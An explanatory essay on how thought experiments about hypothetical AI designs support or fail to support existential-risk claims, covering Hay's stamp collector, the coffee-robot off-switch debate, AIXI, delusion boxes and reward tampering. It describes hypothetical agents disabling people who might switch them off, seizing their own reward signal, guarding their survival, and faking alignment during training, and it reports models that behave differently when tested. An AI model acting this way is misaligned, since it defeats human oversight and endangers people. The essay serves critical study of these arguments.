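# Thought experiments about hypothetical AI designs in reasoning about existential risk

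## Reasoning about machines that do not exist yet

Much of the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity has concerned machines that nobody had built. Philosophers and computer scientists described a system, in words or in mathematics, and worked out what it would do. One such system is a device that a stamp collector connects to the internet for a year. It uses a model of the universe to predict what would follow from each sequence of data it could send. It then counts the stamps collected in each predicted future and sends the sequence that leads to the most.

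The device comes from Nick Hay's article *The Stamp Collecting Device*, which is quoted at length on the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. In Hay's telling, the winning sequence infects the internet, and the world ends up filled with stamps. Hay answers objections to this outcome by pointing out that "we have the device's complete design", which has no step that checks what the owner meant and no number of stamps that counts as enough. Most readers will want to object that a device that clever would notice its owner didn't mean this, or would settle for 170,000 stamps, but either behavior would require adding a step to the design, which would make it a different machine.

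This is a thought experiment, in which the author reasons through an imagined case to reach a conclusion. The case here is a hypothetical design, a description of an AI system written before any such system exists. Hay's conclusion holds for any system that fits the description, even though the argument uses no data. But nobody could build the device as described, because running through every possible year of internet traffic is far beyond any physical computer. The description leaves open whether a machine that people could build would behave the same way.

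### Why there were no data

Engineers learn a good deal about hazards from accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this method is useless for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Under this definition, a world government that froze all progress forever could count, even if everybody lived. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but leave out the case where AI systems hold political control and still allow people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Two people may therefore disagree about how likely an existential catastrophe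 is because they define it differently.

Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the test of the first atomic bomb, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. Nobody could safely find out by setting off the bomb, so the only option was to reason about it beforehand.

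People who worried about AI in the early 2000s were in a similar position. The machines did not exist, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) describes a hypothesis about extinction as one "that we should not test empirically". Their position was worse in one respect, because the bomb's designers had a physical theory to calculate with, and nobody had a comparable theory of how a machine cleverer than any human would behave. Bostrom and others got round this by stipulating the machine's design, so that its behaviour would follow from the stipulation.

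### Agents, goals and expected utility

Most of these designs describe agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on its goals. A final goal is what the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants only as a means. "Wants" is shorthand and implies no feeling; in Hay's device it refers only to counting stamps. Final goals can be very odd. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Getting a boat would be an instrumental goal for this machine, and so would staying in working order until it had finished.

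Bostrom lists three ways to predict something about a machine before it exists. If the designers are competent, the machine will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. Even if its final goal is unknown, some means are useful for so many ends that an intelligent agent would probably adopt them.

To make such predictions exact, theorists give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

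A small example comes from an online exchange of around 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Let delivered coffee have utility 1 and no coffee utility 0. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off first, that the robot otherwise always succeeds, and that pressing the button costs nothing. Then:

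- leaving the person alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- pressing the button: 1 × 1 = 1

The robot presses the button, and would do so even if the chance of being switched off were one in a million, because a maximiser acts on any difference, however small. Russell argued that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this.

Small changes to the model are enough to stop the robot from pressing the button, though. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot for good, its expected utility falls to 0.95 and the robot leaves the button alone. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, objected that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards. If the designer subtracts 10 from the utility of any outcome in which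 the robot harms a person, pressing the button scores −9. Russell answered that the claim was about the optimal action in the model as defined, which left nothing to argue about. The disagreement was over which numbers a real machine would face, which can't be determined from the toy model.

LeCun's safeguard also illustrates misalignment, a gap between the goals a system pursues and those its designers intended. Russell, in lecture slides from 2020, calls machines intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *their* objectives, and beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *ours*. These objectives differ whenever the written objective leaves something out. For example, a penalty for harming people does not protect the cat or the neighbour's coffee. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a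 Problem* (2020), Russell thinks nobody could list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat. LeCun agreed that good objectives are hard to design, but expected people to correct them as problems surfaced, much as societies have long done with laws.

Whether there would be time for corrections depends a good deal on how capable the machine is. A coffee robot with a bad objective is a nuisance, or at worst a danger to people in the room. The catastrophic versions of the argument assume superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Nor do corporations, which are too loosely integrated to count as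 a single intellect and do many things worse than one person would. Bostrom's 2012 paper treats intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. In this sense, a superintelligent machine need not have wise goals, and readers who take "intelligent" to mean "sensible" will find most of these thought experiments baffling.

### Designs, forecasts, stories and experiments

A hypothetical design illustrates what a machine built that way would do, but people often treat it as a prediction and fault it for not coming true. Bostrom's 2002 paper briefly describes a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had suggested something similar about a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture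 about prime numbers. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the hypothesis with the help of AI, and no such disaster followed. Minsky's scenario would now be false as a forecast about the first machine to do the job. The proof does not refute it as a claim about a design, because nobody had built the AI as an all-powerful maximiser with that one final goal. The episode does show that an imagined design reveals little about which machines people will build.

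A forecast has to put a probability on what will happen. In the same paper, Bostrom gives the subjective opinion that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. That figure covers every cause, from engineered viruses to nuclear war, and nobody could derive it from the calculating machine. For AI alone, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne split the forecast into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A hypothetical design assumes that power, so it mostly bears on the second premise and is hardly evidence for the first.

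A good science-fiction author picks events that hold a reader's attention. Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* begins with a weary researcher at a company called MoogleBook who reruns an experiment because a reviewer asked for error bars. The error bars make the scene feel real, but each added detail makes the whole sequence less probable because more things have to happen exactly as written. In 2002 Bostrom warned of a "good-story bias", in which people who encounter ideas about the future mainly in films and novels overestimate the probability of dramatic scenarios and underestimate that of dull ones, such as humanity going extinct without warning. Fiction also tends to include a villain with recognisable motives. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen 2014), Bostrom devised the best-known imagined machine, whose only goal is more paperclips,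 to expose misconceptions about superintelligence that science fiction had encouraged.

Unlike all of these, experiments on real models can surprise the people who set them up. For example, the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes some models that can now tell whether they are in a test or in ordinary use and can change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). This is a fact about particular models rather than a stipulation, and it would not have been evidence if researchers had merely imagined it. It also weakens other experiments, because good behaviour in a test is poorer evidence about a model that can recognise the test. Real systems have therefore not made the older kind of reasoning redundant, though they have given people something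 to check it against.

### Three kinds of hypothetical design

The designs differ in what they leave out. Unlimited agents, such as the stamp collector and the paperclip maximiser, have a simple goal and no limit on their ability or on how far they will go. Writers describe them in ordinary language, usually to show that a harmless-sounding goal can end in disaster. The lack of limits makes the conclusion vivid, but it is also the first assumption a critic will question.

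Idealised mathematical agents are defined by equations and are deliberately false in some respects so that theorists can analyse them, much as a physicist might ignore friction. The central case is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reward-maximising agent with unlimited computation. Russell's coffee robot also belongs here, although it idealises the world rather than the agent, reducing it to a cup of coffee, a person and a button. Theorists can prove things about such models, but the proofs may not hold for a machine with finite memory in a more complicated world. The border with the unlimited agents is not sharp, and Hay's device falls roughly on it because it is an algorithm written out in plain English.

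Some thought experiments propose a safe design by imagining a deliberately constrained agent, and critics look for cases in which it would fail. Examples include an oracle AI, which only answers questions; a tool AI, which works out and displays options without pursuing goals in the world; and a corrigible agent, which does not resist correction or shutdown. Russell and colleagues analysed a robot that is unsure what its objective should be. As the Future of Life Institute describes it, the robot can announce its plan, which gives a person the chance to switch it off, or it can go ahead regardless. If its objective were fixed, it would go ahead and disable the switch. Because it is uncertain, it accepts being switched off, treating the person's decision as evidence that the plan was bad.

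LeCun doubted that any of this was worth doing so early. Until there was some hint of a design for autonomous systems with non-trivial intelligence, LeCun wrote in the 2019 exchange, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". There is now such a hint. In 2025, according to AAP, an AI agent did better than at least 95% of the teams in a big cybersecurity contest. But the complaint also raises the question of what reasoning about imagined designs can establish, and how strongly, and building better machines will not by itself answer that question. Such reasoning might show that a disaster is possible, that it would follow from certain assumptions, or that it is likely, and each of these claims needs more support than the one before. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the coffee-robot debate had noticed they should be arguing about a probability, namely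 how likely it is that seeking power is optimal for an agent, or that an agent learns to seek power in training.

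## What a thought experiment can establish

Philosophers have argued for over a century about how imagining a case could teach anyone about the world, since it involves no new observation. *Thought Experiments* (Brown and Stuart, 2020) reports answers ranging from "We don't really learn anything new" to the view that people have some a priori insight into how nature works, meaning insight that doesn't rest on experience. There is no consensus. The dispute is mostly about physics, which is a good place to look for standards before turning to AI because people have had time to find out which thought experiments in physics were right.

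### Galileo's falling bodies

One example comes up again and again. Aristotle taught that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannon ball and dropping the pair. Since the pair weighs more than the cannon ball, it ought to fall faster than the cannon ball alone. But the musket ball is the slower of the two, so it ought to hold the cannon ball back and make the pair fall more slowly. If H is the speed of the heavy ball and H+L the speed of the pair, Aristotle's theory implies both of these:

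- H+L > H, because the pair is heavier
- H > H+L, because the light ball acts as a drag

That refutes the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), the right answer also follows: all bodies fall at the same speed, so H = L = H+L.

The thought experiment refutes Aristotle more securely than it establishes that all bodies fall alike. Someone who believed that lead falls faster than wood because of its material, whatever its weight, could agree that Aristotle contradicts himself and still deny that all bodies fall alike. The conclusion also holds only where air resistance has little effect.

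In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher John Norton argues that a thought experiment is just an argument presented in a vivid form. He holds that pure thought can only transform what people already know, so any knowledge of nature in the conclusion must come from the premises, including unstated ones. Norton claims both that a person conducting a thought experiment is working through an argument and that the result deserves belief only as far as the written-out argument supports it. Only the second claim, which is about justification rather than psychology, matters for deciding what to believe about AI.

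Norton's best evidence is that thought experiments come in pairs with opposite results. In one, a helicopter rotor pushes down a mass m of air each second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. If the rotor's radius doubles, it sweeps four times the area. If its rate of turning is also halved, the air moves at v/2 and the rotor pushes down 2m of it each second, so the lift is still 2m × v/2 = mv. Repeating these changes forever gives an infinitely large rotor that does not turn and still holds the helicopter up. In the opposing thought experiment, a motionless rotor gives no lift at any size, so an infinitely large one shouldn't either. On Norton's view, one of the two arguments must have a false premise, and here it is the assumption that endless doubling arrives at something physically possible.

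James Robert Brown is at the other extreme. He holds that in a few special cases people grasp the laws of nature directly, though fallibly. One case is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which used no new data and whose result, Brown argues, doesn't follow from old data or from logic alone. Norton objects that nobody could tell when such a grasp had failed. People know that dim light worsens eyesight and that covering one eye impairs depth perception, but they have no comparable list of what impairs insight into laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that being drunk or inattentive probably would. Even if Brown is right about falling bodies, his view offers little help with AI, because what a future machine does depends a good deal on its builders' decisions, which aren't laws of nature.

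Thomas Kuhn and Tamar Gendler fall somewhere in between. For Kuhn, a thought experiment can teach scientists something without new data by exposing a fault in their concepts. Some of Galileo's cases forced Aristotle's followers to distinguish average speed from speed at an instant, which they had conflated. Gendler says people discover what they would expect in the imagined circumstances by asking themselves, and she thinks argument alone could not reorganize their concepts in this way. Norton replies that argument can do this. Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a short deduction, and it changed mathematicians' idea of a set.

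Nick Hay's stamp collector is roughly the kind of thought experiment Kuhn had in mind. The machine is absurdly skilled but has no good sense about what to want, and its description contains no contradiction. A reader who sees this has learnt to distinguish skill from good sense, but has not yet learnt anything about a machine that somebody might build.

### The stamp collector's premises

For that, Norton's test is the most useful, and Hay's case is simple enough to write out in full:

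1. The device sends whichever sequence of data its model predicts will lead to the most stamps.
2. The model's predictions are correct.
3. At least one sequence that it could send would fill the world with stamps.
4. Any sequence that led to that many stamps, or more, would destroy what people need to live.
5. Therefore, the device sends a sequence that destroys what people need to live.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 are true by stipulation because they describe the design. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about the world, so no stipulation about the device can make them true. They draw on ordinary experience: attackers take over computers through the internet, people carry out orders from strangers for money, and paper comes from land that people also use for food. A world full of stamps is a large extrapolation from these facts.

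Premise 3 is the most doubtful. The device's cleverness doesn't support it, because cleverness only helps the device find the best sequence on the list, and the list may not include one that fills the world with stamps. A sceptic could tell a rival story in which the device follows the best available sequence and buys 170,000 stamps at auction before the bank blocks the account. Both stories are easy to picture, but that is very little evidence for either. Norton imagines an electric motor that drives a generator that powers the motor, with a wattmeter showing a surplus. Being able to picture this machine is no reason to doubt the conservation of energy. To decide between the two stamp stories, we would need information about banks, factories and computer security.

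Writing out the premises also shows where a word changes its meaning. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel thinks most arguments for existential accidents rely on toy thought experiments and on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and "goals", and he doubts they are strong evidence. Hay's device has a definite goal. If someone applies the argument to a system that learnt its behaviour from data, "goal" has a looser meaning, so premise 1 needs evidence and can no longer simply be stipulated.

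Nobody can be sure of having found every premise, though. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If it flies through, there is space beyond, and if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it. He concluded that space has no edge and must therefore be infinite. The hidden premise is that anything finite has an edge. A circle is finite and has no edge, and three-dimensional space might be like that too, but people took a long time to work this out.

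### Three grades of conclusion

An argument about an imagined machine can have any of three conclusions. A *possibility claim* is that such a machine could exist. A *conditional claim* is that such a machine would behave in a certain way if somebody built it. A *forecast* is that people will build such machines and that the machines will behave that way. The same story can accompany all three, so it is easy to argue for one and end up believing another.

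To show that something is possible, a thought experiment needs a description that doesn't contradict itself. This is mostly useful against someone who has denied the possibility. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a thought experiment used this way a "necessity refuter". Hay's device, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that any machine clever enough to fill the world with stamps must be too wise to do it. The claim that people could build something like Hay's device is stronger, and it needs an argument from known physics, of the kind called exploratory engineering.

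A conditional claim needs a valid argument and true premises, and the premises have to cover the surroundings as well as the machine. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes objected that thought experiments on personal identity, such as Derek Parfit's people who split like amoebas, leave out the background, so nobody knows what to say about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a reason to add the relevant detail rather than give up on the method. In the AI case, a world that could build anything like a stamp collector would probably contain other very capable machines, some of them guarding banks and power stations, and a thought experiment that puts the device in today's world leaves those machines out.

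When the design is a limiting case, such as a device with unlimited computing power, a conditional claim about real machines also needs a reason to think the behaviour appears before the limit, as Norton's rotor illustrates. For example, a machine that could check only a million sequences might find nothing better than the auction.

A thought experiment can't provide the evidence needed for a forecast. The description of the stamp collector would be the same whether a thousand companies were building one or none were. The evidence has to come from what developers are trying to make, what their training methods produce, and whether anybody would notice a fault in time, and a forecaster has to estimate a probability for each. Russell and LeCun could both have been right in the coffee-robot debate, because Russell was defending a conditional claim about a small model and LeCun was rejecting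 a forecast about what engineers would do.

### One anchor among several

Thought experiments may contribute to a forecast even if they can't supply one alone. The usual forecasting method in machine learning is to extend existing trends. Steinhardt (2022) argues in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that this method undermines itself, because one of the trends is that larger systems acquire abilities nobody designed. The language model GPT-3, for example, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had never explicitly trained it to do so.

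*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) recommends reasoning from several "anchors", or classes of things that future systems might resemble. Current systems are one anchor. Humans are another, and they suggest abilities that machines lacked in 2022, such as planning over months. The third comes from thought experiments in which one imagines the system as a perfect optimiser and works out what it would do. Steinhardt's example of a success is that a system optimised to produce probable text has no built-in reason to be truthful, so one should expect it to repeat common falsehoods. Experimenters in 2021 found that language models do this. The example is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Steinhardt says only that the anchor *would* have predicted the result, and it is easier to pick out the right thought experiment once the result is known.

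*Anchor Weights for ML*, a post in the same series, gives current machine learning a weight of 4 as an anchor, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. Thought experiments get a little under a fifth of the total weight. Steinhardt would accept someone weighting thought experiments twice as heavily as current systems, but thinks a ratio of five to one in either direction is indefensible. By this standard, most machine-learning researchers give philosophy far too little weight, since Steinhardt put the typical researcher's sympathy for it at about zero. Steinhardt also thinks that philosophically minded people undervalue data.

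One commenter objected that such weights mean little without a particular question, because a future system could resemble a human in some ways but not others. That seems right, and the weights also make sense only for forecasts, not for deciding whether the stamp argument is valid.

*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* applies the method to a hypothetical model that, while still in training, already has a reward of its own, different from the one its designers use, and plans perfectly for the long run. After each action, the training process scores the result by the designers' reward and adjusts the model towards whatever scores better. If the model pursues its own reward now, training will make it pursue that reward less. Its best plan is therefore to do what the designers want until training ends and then pursue its own reward. This is called deceptive alignment.

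Steinhardt at first found the argument "pretty crazy and implausible", mainly because models of the time were bad at long-term planning and at understanding their own training. That objection lost its force because those abilities could emerge with scale, but other objections still hold. It is unclear why training would produce a model that maximises any reward of its own, when a model that actually pursues its designers' goals scores just as well. A model might also learn the intended reward long before it could plan a deception. And complicated, specific stories about the future are almost always wrong. Steinhardt concludes that the story probably won't happen as written but that something like it might, and sees this as a reason to inspect how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

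Steinhardt accepts the conditional claim, rejects the literal forecast and keeps a vaguer one. The vaguer forecast has proved fairly accurate, since some models now change their behaviour in tests, though this doesn't show that they have a hidden goal.

Steinhardt trusts thought experiments least on the details. Early ones considered a single AI far more powerful than any other technology around it, whereas there will probably be many systems with a range of abilities. Like Lucretius's edge, the single AI was an assumption that was hard to notice from inside the story. Steinhardt compares the situation in AI to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that would do nothing at 56 layers and, left alone, would kill everyone nearby at 57. Fermi knew from theory and measurement where the threshold was, and had cadmium rods to hold the reaction back. People working on AI had no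 comparable theory or means of control, and Steinhardt hoped to get both by combining thought experiments with carefully chosen real ones.

### Intuitions and fears

The writer Erik Larson takes a much less favourable view in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). He argues that thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about people's own intuitions and fears. He doesn't dismiss the method everywhere, and credits the young Einstein's question about running alongside a beam of light with gradually leading to special relativity. He also discusses Leibniz's mill, a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it. The visitor would find only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing to explain a perception.

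Leibniz's case depends heavily on the visitor's intuition, because no observation would settle whether the mill perceives anything. The stamp collector argument, by contrast, concerns what the device does, which anyone could observe, so it doesn't depend on what the device feels.

Changing the details of a thought experiment can also show whether its conclusion depends on fear. Norton points out that Galileo could have used a brick and a pebble instead of two metal balls, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the balls. Suppose the stamp collector runs an automated factory on a lifeless planet, where the only thing in its way is an interesting rock formation. The device still turns the rock into stamps, but no reader is frightened. So the conditional claim doesn't come from fear, at least if one grants that the factory can process rock.

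Larson's objection is much stronger against premise 3 and against forecasts. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that people's intuitions in thought experiments drew on a store of past experience, and he liked an example from Simon Stevin about whether a chain hung over a frictionless, two-sided ramp will slide. If links are added underneath to close the chain into a loop, any sliding would go on forever. That contradicts everyone's experience, so the chain stays put. Nobody has comparable experience of machines far cleverer than people, so very little supports the intuition that the stamp collector would obviously break out, or the intuition that somebody would obviously catch it.

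Daniel Dennett made a broader version of the complaint in 1985. He called a popular sort of philosophical thought experiment an "intuition pump" and warned that too many rest on faulty common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with another case from Galileo. A passenger on a ship in a smooth sea can toss a ball and watch birds fly about and still not know whether the ship is moving. The thought experiment uses everyday ideas, yet its result is still part of relativity. But physicists could also test that result in many other ways, and people now trust the thought experiment in large part because the result passed those tests.

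Learning about intuitions can still be useful. *How Thought Experiments Increase Understanding* points out that, besides producing knowledge, an imagined case can illustrate a theoretical claim or remove distracting variables. Hay's device leaves out nearly everything except the goal and the search, and many readers discover that they had expected a clever machine to know what its owner meant. A designer who shares that expectation has no reason to add a step to check this, so the intuition can affect how the machine is built.

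## Idealised agents and the AIXI model

The impossible computing power of Hay's stamp collector is an idealisation, a deliberately false assumption of the kind physicists routinely make. In textbooks, a block slides down a plane without friction, and the molecules of an ideal gas take up no room and do not attract one another. Physicists use these assumptions because real cases are too messy to calculate and because, for many questions, the simplified versions give nearly the right answer.

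An idealised model can be roughly right about one question and wrong about another. On a frictionless plane tilted at 30 degrees, a block accelerates at 0.5 times the strength of gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.05, the figure is about 0.46, so the idealised answer is roughly a tenth too high. But the frictionless model also implies that a block will slide down any slope, which is false if there is any friction. With the same coefficient, a block stays put on slopes of less than about three degrees. Similarly, the ideal gas model gives roughly the right pressure at ordinary temperatures, but it implies that a gas never condenses into a liquid, because it leaves out the attraction between molecules that causes condensation. One therefore has to check each conclusion separately, by adding back what the model leaves out and seeing whether the conclusion changes a little or no longer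 holds.

### Exploratory engineering

Measuring a real block can correct a model that ignores friction. For machines that do not exist, the nearest thing to a check is known physical law. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this kind of reasoning exploratory engineering. According to Nesov's *Exploratory Engineering*, its designs lead to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering. The standard example, which predates the name, comes from 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow people to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, although no tool of the time could do it. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the entire Hebrew Bible on an even smaller area.

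In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) extended the idea to AI. They wanted to predict the hazards of whole classes of future agents from their mathematical structure, whereas safety engineers could already test a program or prove things about it, but only once it had been written. Their precedents include the study of spaceflight before Sputnik, Alan Turing's account in the 1930s of what mechanical computers could and could not do, and algorithms for quantum computers that nobody could yet build. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admit to stretching Drexler's definition, because their models might never lead to a useful design. Their closest precedent is Butler Lampson's use of theoretical models in 1973 to identify the "confinement problem", roughly how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Computer security researchers then worked on it.

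All of these precedents are successes, and a fair test of the method would have to count the failures too. The arguments also differ in what they conclude. Feynman made a claim about what is possible, and physics is a good guide to that. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to make conditional claims about how a machine would behave, and physical law hardly restricts what a machine will try to do. They therefore needed an agent whose behaviour follows from its definition, and chose AIXI.

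### How AIXI chooses an action

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. The agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent sends an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. The agent does not know what environment it is in, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as possible by the final step m. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its choice at step k as follows, where the brackets after each "max" and Σ (sum) show what it ranges over:

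aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

It is easiest to read from the right:

- ℓ(q) is the length in bits of a computer program q, which is one hypothesis about how the world works. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simple hypotheses count for more. This weighting is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only the programs that would answer the agent's actions with exactly this sequence of observations and rewards. Any program that contradicts what the agent has already seen drops out.
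- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead, much as a chess player does. Each sum covers everything the environment might return, and each "max" assumes that the agent will then make the best choice open to it.
- "arg max" picks the action with the highest resulting score.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the agent's experience so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. Action A gives a reward of 10 if the 3-bit program is true and nothing otherwise. Action B gives a reward of 50 if the 5-bit program is true and nothing otherwise.

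- A: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50 = 10

The agent picks B, even though B will probably give no reward. If more steps followed, a reward of zero would rule out the 5-bit program, and the agent would switch to A. AIXI does the same with infinitely many programs and a long future.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, explains the particular sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may do better in any single environment. In the miniature case, an agent that always took A would beat AIXI whenever the 3-bit program was true, which AIXI estimates to be four times out of five.

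### Agents that take over their own reward

The AIXI formula doesn't require the reward to come from a satisfied user. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out what AIXI-like agents would do with access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent set its own inputs, including the reward, to anything it likes. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, work earns an average of 0.7 a step, and getting into the box takes ten steps without reward. Over 100 steps, work earns 70 and the box earns 90, so a reward maximiser chooses the box.

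Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can die. An agent that controls its inputs can lose reward only if something damages it. Ring and Orseau found that under reasonable circumstances the reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. They compared it with agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and only the knowledge-seeker behaved entirely as expected. The LessWrong entry *Delusion box* explains that the knowledge-seeker has no use for the box because inputs that the agent controls carry less information about the world.

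Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current into the reward circuitry of their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading, which interferes with the measurement itself, from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the measurement works as designed but captures the wrong thing. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy to the rats' lever, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare the agents to drug addicts. But the analogy fails on the point that matters most for existential risk. The rats pressed the lever even when they could have been eating, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent plans ahead and guards its own survival, which makes it much more dangerous to anyone who might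 want to switch it off.

The survival result depends on how an agent values its own death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent first. Rewards count for half as much with each step. Always playing safe is worth 1 in total and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe policy worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent takes the risk, because death still scores zero. The subtraction would not change the choice of an agent that could not die. Wyeth and Hutter also cite earlier work that found suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Designers may not realise that their choice of reward values also determines whether the agent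 prefers to survive.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard report a related conclusion from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), that an agent dependent on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Dewey's remedy was the value learner, an agent that starts without knowing the preferences it is supposed to satisfy and learns them from evidence. Its designers have to tell it what counts as evidence, and much of the difficulty shifts to that task. If they tell it that a smile shows satisfaction, with no exception for forced smiles, the agent will learn the wrong preferences.

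In 2012, Hibbard proposed defining the agent's utility over its internal model of the world instead of its inputs. A stamp-collecting agent built this way could enter a delusion box and see a million stamps, but its model would contain no more stamps than before, so it would gain no utility from the box. Hibbard's proof requires some prior knowledge of the environment as well as this kind of utility function in place of a reward. He drew the idea from people, most of whom avoid addictive drugs because they foresee a change in their motives that they would not want now. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the idea to current reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewards. The proposal's weakness is that the agent must identify stamps in its model, and a model that a machine has learnt for itself may contain nothing that corresponds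 to "stamp". Demski and Garrabrant consider it an open problem what an agent should do when its goal turns out to rest on the wrong concepts.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent's evidence about what its reward was meant to stand for is ambiguous. If people reward a robot for tidying a room, for example, its goal may be a tidy room or the arrival of the reward signal. Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, and no observation can refute the signal hypothesis, since every reward the robot has received came as a signal.

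The robot can, however, test which hypothesis is true. Suppose tidying earns 10 a step under either hypothesis, while tampering with the signal earns 60 a step if the signal is what counts and nothing if it isn't. Tidying for 100 steps earns 1,000. Tampering once, and continuing only if it works, earns 6,000 if the signal hypothesis is true and 990 if it is false. The test is worth running if the robot gives the signal hypothesis a probability above about 0.2%.

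For this to happen, the robot must think of the signal hypothesis, which takes something like human-level imagination, and it must not start out almost certain that the tidy room is what matters. It must also have some action that can reach the signal. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that simple systems with few possible actions have no such action, but that it is more plausible for an advanced system with internet access to have one. The robot must also be able to defeat people who try to stop it. If all these conditions hold, an advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, presumably because more energy can always make the signal a little more secure. That last step needs much more support than the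 claim that the robot would tamper with the signal.

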